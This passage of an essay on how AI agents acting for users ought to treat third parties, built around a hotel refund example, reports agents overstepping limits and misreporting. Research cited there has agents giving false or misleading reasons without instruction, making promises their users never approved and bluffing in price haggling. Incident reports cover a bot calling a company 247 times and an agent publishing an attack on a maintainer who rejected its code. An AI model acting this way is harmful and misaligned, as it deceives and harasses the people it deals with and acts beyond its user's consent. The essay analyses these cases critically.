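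Bargaining positions are harder to judge. Suppose Ruth wants the full $240 but would accept a $120 credit. The comment on Rule 4.1 says that people don't ordinarily take a party's statements about what it would settle for as statements of fact, so a lawyer may say a client won't accept less when the client would. This convention makes sense between lawyers who know it, but much less when an agent asks a clerk for a kindness, because the clerk has no reason to think she is in a negotiation. The agent can ask for $240 and keep Ruth's minimum to itself, but it shouldn't say she would refuse a credit. That bluff could also cost Ruth money, since a clerk who can offer only credits may believe the agent and offer nothing.

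The rule covers only what a lawyer *knows* to be false. An agent often has only its user's word, so it should say "Ruth tells me that her father is in hospital" rather than vouch for it. But many agents can read their users' email and calendars, so they know more about their users than most lawyers know about their clients. If Ruth's agent has read her message to a friend about the rain, it can't claim not to know the truth when she later tells it to say her father is in hospital.

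### What agents do when someone asks why

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested agents that had a private reason and were persistently questioned about it. In a simulated company, four employees each relied on an agent to settle who would do which job. One of the two data scientists, Alice or Carol, had to work with Bob on a search project, and the other with Dan on a review.

Alice and Carol had each told a colleague in private messages that she wouldn't work with Bob because of repeated harassment and sexist comments. Their agents could read these messages but had been told not to reveal or hint at anything the women had shared privately. Both women were much better prepared for the search project than for the review, so their agents had no good public reason to ask for the review. Dan's agent ran the discussion and kept asking what the real obstacle was.

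Alice's agent then had four options:

- It could **deceive** the others with a false or misleading reason.
- It could **disclose** that Alice wanted to avoid Bob.
- It could **withhold** the reason and keep asking for the review, which would leave the search project unstaffed unless Carol's agent gave way.
- It could **concede** and let Alice work with Bob.

Taraz and colleagues ran this ten times with each of seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Of the 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol, 135 tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons, though nobody had told them to. Forty-one made at least one false claim, such as that Alice was well prepared for the review. The other 66 used true facts to mislead, for example by presenting the review as a chance for her to learn. This mostly didn't work, and only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both jobs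 properly staffed.

Taraz and colleagues also varied what the agents' instructions said about confidentiality. The figures below are shares of the 140 agents given each version of the instructions. An agent could both disclose and deceive, and a few never tried to avoid Bob.

| Confidentiality instruction | Disclosed the wish to avoid Bob | Made a false claim | Misled with true facts | Sought the review without deceiving |
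|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| General | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Strong and specific | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

The instructions protected Alice's secret very well, but they also made things worse for her colleagues. With no instruction, 38% of agents sought the review without deceiving anyone, compared with only about 20% with either instruction. Many agents that might otherwise have given the real reason apparently made up a more presentable one, when they could have said that they would rather not explain.

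Ordering the agents not to lie didn't help. In a version with 100 agents, adding "never lie on Alice's behalf" to the strong instruction resulted in 30 false claims, compared with 28 without it. The agents' written reasoning suggests that the order did little because agents could convince themselves they weren't lying. Of the 41 agents that made false claims in the main experiment, 20 had noted beforehand that the claim was untrue, and 18 of those then talked themselves out of the doubt. Carol's agent, for example, reasoned that calling her strong for the review would contradict the evidence, but later decided that doing so was "not a lie".

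Agents also gave secrets away without noticing. Before posting, they tended to check whether a message mentioned Bob's name or the harassment, but not what a reader could work out from it. Several wrote that "the pairing" on the search project was the problem. Bob was the only person Alice could be paired with on it, and he could read the channel.

Two commercial models did somewhat better. Claude Opus 5 made false claims in 4 of 20 cases, though it used true facts to mislead in 11. GPT-5.6-sol made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20, partly because it disclosed the secret more often. But in another experiment, where a colleague offered Alice's agent a meeting that clashed with Bob's, GPT-5.6-sol used that meeting as an excuse in 8 of 10 runs. When Alice had no wish to avoid Bob, agents usually asked the colleague to move theirs.

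Some agents also made promises on behalf of people who hadn't agreed to them. Across all nine models, 31 of 180 agents offered the other data scientist a favour, such as reviewing her work, and neither Alice nor Carol had approved the offers. Claude Opus 5 did this in 11 of 20 cases and GPT-5.6-sol never did. The offers almost never changed the outcome. A hotel agent might similarly promise that Ruth will stay again in spring.

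### Misleading claims in a bargain

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents haggle over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. Each agent had a limit, the highest price it would pay or the lowest it would accept, and in most trials at least one agent didn't know the other's limit. Another model then rated how honest the agents were about their own limits, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete helpfulness. A score of 2 meant withholding information without lying.

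All five models averaged below 2, with scores from 0.96 to 1.81 depending on the model, its role and what each side knew. They seldom lied outright, but made many misleading claims. One seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". Misleading the buyer didn't seem to help the seller. With every model, the buyer got the larger share of the gain even when only the seller knew both sides' price limits. Training a small model to maximise its profit improved its deals but made it less honest.

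These scores are less worrying than they look, because the agents were misleading each other about the prices they would accept, the one subject on which Rule 4.1 lets lawyers bluff. An agent that overstates its lowest price for rice won't necessarily invent a sick parent. The Trilemma results are more worrying in the hotel clerk's case, because those agents gave false reasons to people who had asked a sincere question.

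### Would they lie to a real clerk?

Taraz and colleagues used a single scenario and don't claim that their rates apply elsewhere, so their results don't show that four in five agents would mislead a hotel clerk. The employees in the scenario had told their agents that they would be unavailable and not to wait for approval, so the agents couldn't ask them what to say. Some models also showed signs of suspecting a test. The colleagues who heard the false reasons were other agents, which couldn't look hurt or check with the employee in person.

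Ruth's agent is in a much easier position. Most people would happily give a reason like hers, and she can answer a text message. But in other ways the agent has more incentive to lie on the hotel call, because it has a definite sum of money to win, the clerk can't easily check what it says, and nobody will compare its story with Ruth's inbox. We won't know how often agents lie in real calls until someone records a large number of them. The simulations show that current models can produce a convincing false reason without being told to deceive, and that telling them to be discreet can make this more likely.

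### When the clerk asks for proof

Suppose the clerk is sympathetic but asks the agent to send something from the hospital. The agent should first find out what the hotel needs. A clerk who asks for proof may want only a date and a surname, so a letter with the diagnosis covered could be enough. The agent can also ask who will see the letter and whether the hotel will keep it.

Then the agent should check with Ruth, even if the letter is in an inbox it can read. Ruth may have given the agent access to her email to find the booking, but that doesn't mean she wants it to forward her father's medical records. The records are also about him, so Ruth should ask him if he is well enough. She may decide that $240 isn't worth sharing them.

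The clerk may have other questions, and Ruth's agent can answer most of them without bothering her:

| The clerk asks | The agent can say | It should check with Ruth before it |
|---|---|---|
| "Is he really in hospital?" | "Ruth tells me he went in on Thursday." | shows any evidence |
| "What's wrong with him?" | "I don't share medical details." | names the illness, the ward or the hospital |
| "Can you send a letter?" | "I'll ask her. Could the diagnosis be covered?" | sends any document |
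| "Would she take a credit?" | "I'll ask her." | accepts one or reveals her minimum |
| "Will she stay with us again?" | "I can't promise that for her." | makes any promise |

The agent can decline politely and truthfully by saying "I don't share medical details." If it has read the letter, saying "I don't know what's wrong with him" would be a lie. It should also decline consistently. If it confirms that the illness isn't a stroke or a broken hip but won't answer when the clerk mentions cancer, it has more or less told her that he has cancer. Naming a specialist hospital can also reveal the illness, much as "the pairing" pointed to Bob.

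An agent also mustn't forge a hospital letter or quietly change a date on a real one, even though it could write a convincing fake in a few seconds. It may cover the diagnosis with a black bar, because the clerk can see that something is missing and can ask for more if she needs it.

The clerk may say she can't help without a letter. Ruth can then let the agent send one, ask whether the hotel would accept something less revealing, such as a short call from Ruth herself, or give up the $240. The agent can explain what each option involves. It shouldn't try to get the refund by claiming that the hospital doesn't issue letters.

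A lie is easiest to defend when the truth would have worked just as well. Suppose Ruth's father is healthy, and she cancelled because she had a miscarriage. She tells the agent, "Just say my dad's ill." The hotel would very likely have refunded her willingly if it had known the real reason, and the lie spares her from telling a stranger something painful. Many decent people would tell this lie for a friend.

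A guest who cancelled because of the rain could give her agent the same instruction, and the hotel couldn't tell the two apart. If agents repeat whatever illness their users choose, clerks will stop believing any of them, and guests whose parents really are in hospital will have to send letters to prove it. The agent can instead say that Ruth had a medical emergency she would rather not describe, which is true and nearly as persuasive. Some clerks will accept that, but others will insist on details, so the agent should warn Ruth before it calls that she may lose her $240.

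## How often may an agent ask again?

Suppose Ruth's agent has asked honestly for the $240 and the clerk has said no. Another call would cost about ten cents and take none of Ruth's time, so an agent that considers only her refund has almost no reason to stop. Whether it may call again depends mainly on what happened last time and on whether the hotel owes her the money.

### Five kinds of second contact

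An agent that hears nothing for a week can reasonably send one reminder, since its first email may have gone unread. If there is still no answer, the next step depends on whether the recipient owes one. A company that owes a refund has to answer, so the agent shouldn't take its silence as a no. Someone who restores bicycles as a hobby doesn't owe a stranger a reply, and many people find it easier to ignore an email than to write a refusal, so the agent should take silence after one reminder as a no.

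Correcting an error hardly counts as asking again. If the clerk refused because she thought Ruth had failed to turn up, the agent can point out that Ruth cancelled on Thursday. The agent should be just as quick to correct mistakes that helped its user. If it told the clerk that the hotel had resold the room and then finds that it misread the website, it has to tell the clerk, even if the refund is already on its way.

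An appeal takes the request to someone with more authority. Clerks often refuse because they aren't allowed to agree, and a manager who reviews their decisions expects to hear from guests. One appeal is usually enough for an exception, and the agent should ask the clerk where to send it instead of looking for a director's private address. Personal favours have no appeal process, so if the bicycle restorer says no, the agent should not write to his wife.

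An agent may contact someone again if it has new information that could change their decision. For example, it might learn on Saturday that the hotel had sold Ruth's room to someone else, which is a better argument than any it had on Friday. But an agent could also hold back facts to justify more calls, so it should give its main reasons at the start and treat as new only what it has learned since or what the other side has asked for.

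An agent with none of these grounds shouldn't repeat a request for a favour or an exception after someone with authority has refused it. The request was legitimate partly because the clerk could refuse, and she did. If a fourth identical call succeeds, it's probably because she is tired of refusing.

A refusal doesn't end an entitlement. The hotel still owes Ruth the money after the clerk says it doesn't, and she may keep claiming it for as long as the law allows. But her agent gains little by repeating the claim to the same clerk when a complaints department, a regulator or a small claims court could overrule the clerk's decision.

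Smart Customer Service's *Companies Need to Set AI Agent Interaction Policies and Procedures* describes a bot that phoned a streaming service to cancel a man's subscription. The company refused because its policy required customers to make contact themselves. The bot called back, got the same answer, and then called another 247 times. The story comes from an executive who was about to sell tools for dealing with such bots, so he had a reason to pick a striking example. The man was probably entitled to cancel, but the bot should have told him about the policy after the first refusal. He could then have called once himself, or complained that the company made cancelling too hard.

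### An instruction to keep going

Some users now tell their agents to persist. Forward Future's *The refund follow-up loop* is a ready-made instruction for users to paste into an agent. The agent starts a claim through a support channel the user has approved, keeps a short case note, and follows up on every reply, promise and deadline. It treats a pending refund as progress, and may stop only when the money arrives or when it cannot continue without the user.

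This design suits refunds that a company owes, since they often stall when a customer mistakes a promise for a payment. Under the accompanying notes, the agent must also give truthful information and go back to the user for any new permission.

But the instruction contains nothing about refusals. The advice to use it when someone owes you a refund is in the notes, outside the text that users copy. If Ruth pasted that text into her agent, the agent could treat the clerk's refusal as one more reply to follow up.

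So much depends on whether the agent correctly judges that the company owes the money, and language models can get this badly wrong. *Using AI to write complaint letters* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes a cruise passenger who bought a $25,000 ring on board and regretted it once she got home. Claude told her that she was a victim of fraud and "predatory sales practices", and advised her to dispute the charge with her card company at once. She did so, although she still had the ring. Her best hope had been to get an exception from the jeweller, but she was now pursuing the refund as if it were owed to her.

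Couch-Friedman, who takes up travellers' complaints for the website The Points Guy, finds that AI-written letters often read like aggressive legal briefs. Some cite laws that don't exist, and nearly all end with inflated demands, accusations of fraud and a hard deadline for a reply. Companies often ignore them, and a few customers risk being blacklisted. She mostly hears from people whose complaints have failed, so we can't judge from her experience how many such letters succeed. The deadlines would be a particular problem if an agent followed up on every one, because it could invent a deadline and then call again when it passed.

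### Limits that people already live under

American debt collectors have the most exact limits. Under Regulation F, the federal rule set out in eCFR's *Communications in connection with debt collection*, the law presumes that a collector is harassing someone if it phones them about one debt more than seven times in seven days, or phones again within seven days of a conversation about that debt. Because a conversation normally rules out further calls for a week, the seven-call limit applies mostly to unanswered calls.

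A debtor can also end the contact by writing that she refuses to pay. The collector may then contact her only to confirm that it is giving up or to tell her about remedies it may use, such as a lawsuit. The rule protects outsiders even more. A collector may normally contact a neighbour only once to ask where the debtor lives. It may go back if the neighbour invites it to, or if it reasonably believes the first answer was wrong or incomplete and the neighbour now has a better one.

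A collector who keeps to the seven-call limit can still be harassing someone. According to the official commentary in CFPB's *Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*, two unanswered calls within five minutes, all seven calls in one day, or ignoring an earlier refusal to pay can each count against a collector. Seven unanswered calls and a stream of emails in the same week probably amount to harassment together, even if neither would alone. The warning about emails was sensible, since the National Consumer Law Center (2022) found that collectors apparently kept to the call limits after the rule took effect, while many consumer advocates saw more emails and texts. Some advocates cautioned that collectors had also changed their practices during the pandemic, so the rule's effect was hard to isolate.

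Regulation F sets a number, but British public bodies tend to describe excessive contact instead. In *How we work with unreasonably behaviour around complaints*, Housing 21, which provides housing for older people, adopts the definition used by the Local Government Ombudsman, which covers English councils. Under this definition, people are unreasonably persistent if the nature or frequency of their contacts hinders work on their own complaint or on other people's. Housing 21 adds that being determined does not by itself make someone unreasonably persistent. In its *Policy on the management of unreasonable complainant behaviour*, the ombudsman similarly objects to persistent contacts with its own office that distract staff but add nothing to what they know about the case.

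These bodies usually warn people before restricting them. North York Moors National Park Authority's *Policy on the management of unreasonable complainant behaviour* lists repeatedly arguing a point without new evidence as an example of unreasonable behaviour. The authority explains the problem, asks the person to change, and may limit contact if they don't. Even a restricted person can make a new complaint, which Welwyn Hatfield Borough Council's *Unreasonably persistent and abusive behaviour policy* treats separately, rejecting any blanket policy of ignoring such complaints. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Managing unreasonable actions by complainants* says such care matters because organisations have far more power than the individuals who complain to them.

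British freedom of information law lets public authorities refuse "vexatious" requests. In the leading case, Alan Dransfield had asked Devon County Council about lightning protection on a footbridge. The request was short and polite but followed a long series of others on related subjects. In January 2013 a tribunal ruled against him after considering the burden on staff, his motive, the value of the request, and any harassment or distress it caused. In 2015 the Court of Appeal agreed with the result but gave more weight to whether a requester has any reasonable basis for thinking the information would be of value. Under a separate provision, an authority that has answered a request needn't answer a similar one from the same person until a reasonable interval has passed.

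American lawyers have a looser limit. Rule 4.4 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules forbids lawyers from using means that have no substantial purpose other than to embarrass, delay or burden a third person. A lawyer may therefore burden third parties quite heavily if doing so serves the client.

### Which of these limits suit agents?

Debt collectors and complainants say they are owed something. An agent asking for a favour has a weaker claim on people's time, so it should contact them less often than a debt collector may. Seven calls in a week would be far too many when asking a hotel for a waiver. A hotel pays its clerks to answer guests, which justifies some extra calls to the front desk but doesn't justify calling a clerk's own phone.

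Several details of Regulation F would suit agents. The week's pause after a conversation distinguishes getting an answer from failing to get through. Counting all channels together matters even more for software, which can phone, email and fill in a form within a minute. The rule about neighbours is a good model for contacting strangers, because an agent seeking free advice from an expert should normally ask only once.

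Under Reading Borough Council's *Persistent Complainants Policy* (2020), the council counts a representative and the person who instructed them together when it decides who is unreasonably persistent. An agent and its user need to be counted together too. Otherwise Ruth could get a new set of attempts by switching from Muse to Grok Bot or opening a second account.

Regulation F's ban on calling "with intent to annoy, abuse, or harass" is harder to apply to agents, because an agent may not intend any of these. In its commentary, the CFPB assumes that collectors intend the natural consequences of their actions when it weighs whether one who stayed under the call limit still broke the rule. A developer can likewise consider whether a pattern of calls would wear most people down, without deciding whether the agent intends that.

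Rule 4.4 of the ABA Model Rules, which bars lawyers from using means with no substantial purpose other than to embarrass, delay or burden a third person, is a poor guide for agents. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour won't phone a hotel six times over $240, so the profession hardly needs a rule against it. An agent's sixth call would probably satisfy the rule, because it has a tiny chance of getting the $240.

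The ombudsmen's approach depends on staff recognising a persistent person and warning them. A dozen hotel clerks on different shifts may never notice that the same agent keeps calling, so the agent has to keep count itself. These limits also do little to reduce the total number of calls, since 150 agents that each call once for a different guest would comply with all of them.

### The agent that fought back

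In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh describes what happened after he refused an agent's request in February 2026. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent, MJ Rathbun, ran on the OpenClaw software and had offered a change that would make the code slightly faster. The refusal was routine, because the project accepts new code only when a human who understands it is involved. The maintainers had also reserved the task for beginners, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to make the change himself.

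The agent looked through his past contributions and published a post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". In a second post, it listed lessons it had learned, including "Fight back". It later apologised and kept offering code to other projects.

Outsiders don't know exactly how much a person was involved in this. Shambaugh found that the agent had published the post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity, which he considers good evidence that it was acting on its own. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment.

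The agent had better options than publishing its post. It could see from Shambaugh's policy what was missing, so it could have asked its operator to take part and show that they understood the change. It could also have asked once whether the project ever made exceptions. The post gave the maintainers no new reason to accept the code, and it made refusing harder for the person who had said no.

Shambaugh didn't give in, and the maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth it. But he estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had read its post but not his account. A more timid volunteer might accept bad code to avoid that kind of publicity.

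Debt collectors and people who pursue complaints already face rules on what they publish about others. Regulation F forbids collectors from publishing lists of people who allegedly refuse to pay. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Respectful behaviour policy* (2025) covers what people say about its staff online as well as what they say to them directly. An agent should report a refusal to its user and publish nothing about the person who refused. A user who wants to criticise the decision in public can do so under their own name.

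### When another call isn't worth making

Suppose Ruth's agent asks the clerk for a waiver, then appeals to the manager, and then asks the manager again. The first attempt has a 30% chance of success, the second has a 10% chance if the first fails, and the third has a 3% chance if both fail. Each attempt costs $8 in staff time, more than a simple ten-minute call would, because someone has to read the notes and may have to consult a colleague.

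A simple test is to make an attempt only if

p × V > c

where p is its chance of success, V is the amount at stake and c is what the attempt costs everyone involved. The agent's own ten cents make no difference to the answers here, so the table leaves them out.

| Attempt | Chance of success | Worth to Ruth | Cost to the hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the clerk | 30% | $72.00 | $8 |
| Appealing to the manager | 10% | $24.00 | $8 |
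| Asking the manager again | 3% | $7.20 | $8 |

The third attempt fails the test, because it would use up $8 of someone else's time for an expected gain of $7.20.

An agent that counted only its own costs would keep calling until a call was worth less than ten cents to Ruth, when the chance of success fell below about 0.04%. If the chance falls by two-thirds with each attempt after the third, the agent would make six attempts. The last four could use $32 of staff time but would together be worth less than $11 to Ruth. If the invented hotel refused 144 agents in a month and each made five more calls, the extra calls would cost it $5,760, four times what it used to give away in waivers.

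The test is lenient towards favours and exceptions because it counts Ruth's gain in full and ignores the hotel's loss. A waiver only moves $240 from the hotel to Ruth, while the staff time spent on her request can't be recovered. The transfer may still do some good overall, because $240 probably matters more to her than to a hotel chain, and a grateful guest may come back. If each dollar transferred does 25 cents' worth of good overall, the three attempts are worth $18, $6 and $1.80, and only the first passes.

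The test doesn't measure fairness. If each new clerk had a 30% chance of giving in, regardless of earlier refusals, every call would be worth $72 and would pass the test, even though the agent would be looking for the most lenient employee. An agent should use the test only to rule out attempts that would otherwise be fair.

The test doesn't apply to debts. A company that owes someone $5 can't refuse to discuss the debt just because the discussion would cost $8. The test would also reward obstruction, because a company could make each call longer and less likely to succeed until every agent applying the test gave up.

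### Firms that refuse by waiting

The best argument for persistent agents is that some firms rarely say no and instead put people on hold, promise a call that never comes, or send them to a department that sends them back. This sludge can be very profitable because many people eventually give up.

Suppose a firm owes 80 customers $240 each and puts everyone off three times before paying. If half of the remaining customers give up each time, only ten get their money and the firm keeps $16,800. If all 80 instead have agents that never give up, the firm pays the full $19,200 and also handles 320 contacts, which cost it $2,560 at $8 each. Paying everyone at the first request would have reduced the contact cost to $640. Delay therefore loses the firm $1,920, whereas it saved over $16,000 when customers gave up. If the firm stops delaying as a result, customers without agents benefit too.

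Firms gain when people give up, whether or not the firms plan it. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that people with insurance from HealthCare.gov appealed against fewer than 1% of the in-network claims that insurers denied in 2023. Insurers reversed their decision in 44% of those appeals. People probably appealed when they had a strong case, so we can't assume that 44% of all denials were wrong, but many patients must have paid bills that an appeal would have cancelled. Some firms have also made it hard to leave. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Amazon staff called the process for cancelling a Prime subscription "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the case, which also concerned how it signed people up.

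Consumers often spend hours in automated systems without getting any real help, according to the Office of Assemblymember Zbur's *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (2026). The bill became a California law that sets a standard for this kind of evasion by letting customers of large businesses ask for a human. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

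The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) requires a business to make a good-faith effort to connect the customer with a person within 15 minutes, or else book an appointment within one business day. An earlier draft allowed only five minutes. Once a person has answered, the business must also try to keep the customer's total waiting time under an hour. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to emails, web forms or voicemails, and hospitals are largely exempt. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

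The law entitles a customer to reach someone, though that person may still refuse a refund. It defines a customer as a natural person living in California and makes no provision for agents, so a business might argue that the deadline doesn't apply to a request from software. Agents can still use the deadline as a guide. If Ruth lived in California and her agent asked a large hotel chain at two o'clock for a person, the agent could reasonably expect to reach one or get an appointment by a quarter past. The chain would find it hard to explain several missed deadlines, though one wouldn't prove bad faith.

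Agents can easily mistake overwork or absence for evasion, because a guesthouse whose owner is at a funeral is just as silent as a firm that hopes its customers will give up. This is a reason to space out reminders, to ask for a date by which to expect an answer, and to be gentler with small businesses than with large ones.

### A rule for stopping

When an agent asks for a favour or an exception, a refusal from someone with authority ends the matter. An evasive reply is not an answer, so the agent may ask again for a clear yes or no. When the agent is claiming an entitlement, neither a refusal nor an evasion ends the claim, but the agent should then take it elsewhere.

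| What happened | If the request is for an exception or favour | If the third party owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody replied | Send one reminder after about a week, then stop | Send one reminder with a date, then use the complaints procedure |
| Someone delayed or passed the request on | Follow it once, ask who will decide and when, then stop if nobody does | Follow it once, keep a record, then complain to someone outside the firm |
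| Someone without authority said no | Ask once for the person who can decide | Ask once for the person who can decide |
| Someone with authority said no | Stop, unless there is an error to correct or important new information | Offer the user an appeal, a regulator or a court |
| Someone asked for no more contact | Stop completely | Stop calling, and leave formal steps to the user |

The week is only a default. An agent asking about tomorrow's hospital appointment can't wait that long. If a manager promises an answer by Tuesday, the agent should wait until Wednesday before asking again. Everything the user and their agents send should count towards the same limits, whatever channel they use.

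The rule gives firms a reason to answer requests for exceptions clearly, because a firm can stop the calls with a plain no but not with silence. Firms could abuse the rule if a plain no also ended claims to money they owed, so the agent has to work out whether it is asking for an exception or claiming a debt before it applies the rule. If it can't tell, it should ask which term the firm is relying on.

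In Ruth's case, the clerk says she can't waive charges and gives the agent the manager's email address. The agent writes to the manager, mentions the clerk's answer and explains why Ruth cancelled. If the manager refuses, the agent tells Ruth that the hotel has said no and that it won't ask again unless something changes. If the manager doesn't reply, the agent sends one reminder a week later. If there is still no reply, it tells Ruth that nobody answered, so that she doesn't think the hotel considered her request and turned it down.

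## How could these norms be written down?

An agent needs instructions it can apply during a phone call. Companies that build AI models already publish documents on how they want the models to behave, and these affect how an agent treats third parties such as hotel clerks.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes the people Claude acts for, called its principals, from people whose interests it should take into account. Ruth is a principal, and the clerk is in the second group. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. So if Claude calls the hotel for Ruth, it shouldn't lie to the clerk or wear her down, but it doesn't have to argue the hotel's case for keeping the $240.

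Anthropic relies mostly on Claude's judgement. Askell and colleagues say that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but that they often fail in situations nobody foresaw. They say Claude should generally put ethics ahead of helpfulness when the two conflict. They also say that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, so Claude can't assume that giving up on Ruth's refund has no downside.

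OpenAI added principles for agents to its Model Spec in September 2025, and in its *Model Release Notes* compared an agent to a consultant who works for a client under an agreed scope of work. In the version OpenAI (2025) published that October, the agent and the user must agree on what the agent may pursue, what it may spend or disturb along the way, and when it must stop and check. Every scope needs a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent proposes a $4,000 budget and says it will finish within 24 hours.

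The 2025 version also counts sending an email as a side effect, along with spending money and deleting files. An agent should keep side effects small and prefer the actions that disrupt people least, including people who aren't its users.

OpenAI published a larger revision of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, after smaller updates in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version is organised around five values, including care, which covers attending to the people a model's actions affect and following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that OpenAI still writes rules of action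 where Anthropic describes a character, and that the gap may have widened, although the revision sounds like a move towards Anthropic's approach.

One of the changes could matter to clerks. OpenAI gives each principle a level of authority. Users can't override those at the top level, called root, but they can explicitly override those at the user level. Mowshowitz points out that the principle on controlling side effects has moved from root to user level. He regrets this, though he reports that Claude Opus saw no practical difference. Suppose Ruth tells her agent that she doesn't care how much it bothers the hotel. In 2025 the agent had a root-level reason to ignore her. Now it would have to rely on OpenAI's other principles, such as minimising harm, to justify ignoring her.

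Neither company promises that its models always behave as described. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes a similar admission from OpenAI.

### One phone call, two styles

Suppose the manager has refused Ruth a refund, and Ruth texts her agent, "Dad's worse and I really need that money. Please try once more." An agent that relies on judgement might weigh a ten-minute call against the distress of someone whose father is in hospital, and decide to call. If she asks again the next evening, it could reason the same way. Each call is defensible on its own, but five of them amount to harassment.

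Askell and colleagues say firm rules make most sense when mistakes would be very serious, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model. The first doesn't apply here, but the other two fit repeated calls well. Ruth isn't trying to manipulate anyone, but a less honest user would soon learn which texts lead to another call. A fixed limit on contacts is therefore consistent with Anthropic's own reasons for preferring judgement.

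Recorded limits can fail to protect third parties. OpenAI suggests recording a scope in a form with fields for the tools an agent may use, the latest time it may act, the maximum cost, any constraints on the tools, and additional details. Ruth's form might allow phone and email for two weeks at a cost of up to $5. If each call costs ten cents, the agent could phone the hotel 50 times and stay within every limit. At ten minutes a call, it would use more than eight hours of the clerks' time. The cost field covers only what Ruth pays, but most of the request burden falls on the hotel. A limit on calls could go under "additional details", but someone has to think of adding it.

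A limit can also be too strict. Suppose that on the agent's last permitted call, the clerk says, "The manager's in on Monday, could you ring back then?" An agent that follows its limit literally would give up just as someone offered to help. And if the clerk mentions that the kitchen is flooding, a considerate caller would offer to try later, even though nobody would have written a rule for that situation.

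A numerical limit is better than judgement for deciding when to stop, because the agent is then under pressure from the person it is supposed to please, but judgement is better for choosing words, noticing that the clerk is busy and deciding whether a new fact is worth mentioning.

### What people expect of a model acting for them

Anyone writing these norms also has to decide whether an agent should behave as a considerate person would, or better than that. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied this question using two simple games about dividing money.

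In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum with another, who has to accept. Niszczota and Antoniou showed 1,153 people in the UK all eleven ways of splitting £10 in whole pounds. Half read that a person had chosen the split, and half that the person had left the choice to a language model. Participants rated each split from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate, and could earn 50p for matching the most common answer. The ratings therefore reflect what people thought others would find acceptable, which is close to a social norm.

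An equal split got the highest rating whoever made the choice. But eight of the eleven splits, from giving nothing to giving £7, got lower ratings when the model made them. The largest drop was 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, for giving £4.

The equal split fell by almost as much, 0.20, so some participants may have disliked leaving the decision to software. That can't be the whole explanation, because splits of £8 or more didn't fall significantly. People seem to be harder on a model that favours its own user.

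In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, in which case neither player gets anything. In one study, 1,505 people in the US judged how appropriate it would be to reject each split. They found rejecting a low offer from a model about as appropriate as rejecting the same offer from a person. They also found it as appropriate for a model to reject an offer on its user's behalf as for the user to reject it. But they found it more appropriate to reject a generous offer of more than half when it came from a model than when it came from a person. Niszczota and Antoniou think this is because people don't want a model to be unfair to the person it works for.

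What people call appropriate may differ from what they do. An earlier study by Borthakur and colleagues, which Niszczota and Antoniou discuss, found that players were more likely to reject low offers from an AI than from a person, and less likely to reject high ones.

A refund request is closer to the second game, because the clerk can say no, though refusing is easier for her than for a player, who has to give up money to do it. These results suggest a sensible default. When the other side can refuse, an agent may ask for about as much as a decent person would, and should ask for the full $240 if that is what its user wants. When nobody can refuse, as with an online form that pays out automatically, the agent should be more careful than most people are.

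### A record to fill in before the first call

The norms could take the form of a short record that the agent completes before it contacts anyone. It borrows the idea of a written scope and a timer from OpenAI, and adds lines for the people on the other side. For Ruth's booking, it might look like this:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of request | Exception. The rate is non-refundable, and the terms have no clause on family emergencies. |
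| Who can grant it | Not known yet. Ask the front desk who decides. |
| True grounds | Ruth says that her father went into hospital on Thursday and that she cancelled because of it. |
| Evidence it may share | Her name, the booking number and the fact that a parent is in hospital. No diagnosis, and no documents unless she agrees. |
| Who may be displaced | Nobody who is owed the room or the money. |
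| Contacts and interval | Three at most, counting phone, email and web forms together. A week before any reminder. |
| What ends the attempt | A yes, a no from someone who can decide, a request to stop, or the third contact. |
| What it may promise | Nothing. Take any offer of a credit back to Ruth. |
| Expiry | Three weeks after the first contact. |

Three contacts are enough to call the desk, write to the manager and send one reminder. The limit doesn't cover corrections, calls the hotel invites, or one further contact about important new information. There is no line for whether the agent says it is an AI, because it always should.

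The first line matters most, because a refusal ends a request for an exception but not a claim to a debt. An agent that has to write down "exception", with the reason, is less likely to start accusing the hotel of keeping money it owes. If the agent can't tell which kind of request it is making, it should write "not clear" and ask the hotel.

At the gym in Melbourne, the line about displaced parties would have required the agent to write down that three people were ahead of its user on the waitlist and had a claim to their places before it tried to move him up. A model can write that and carry on regardless, so the line also needs to limit what the agent can ask for. If the agent lists anyone who would lose something they are due, it may ask only for things that don't affect that person's place, such as an extra class.

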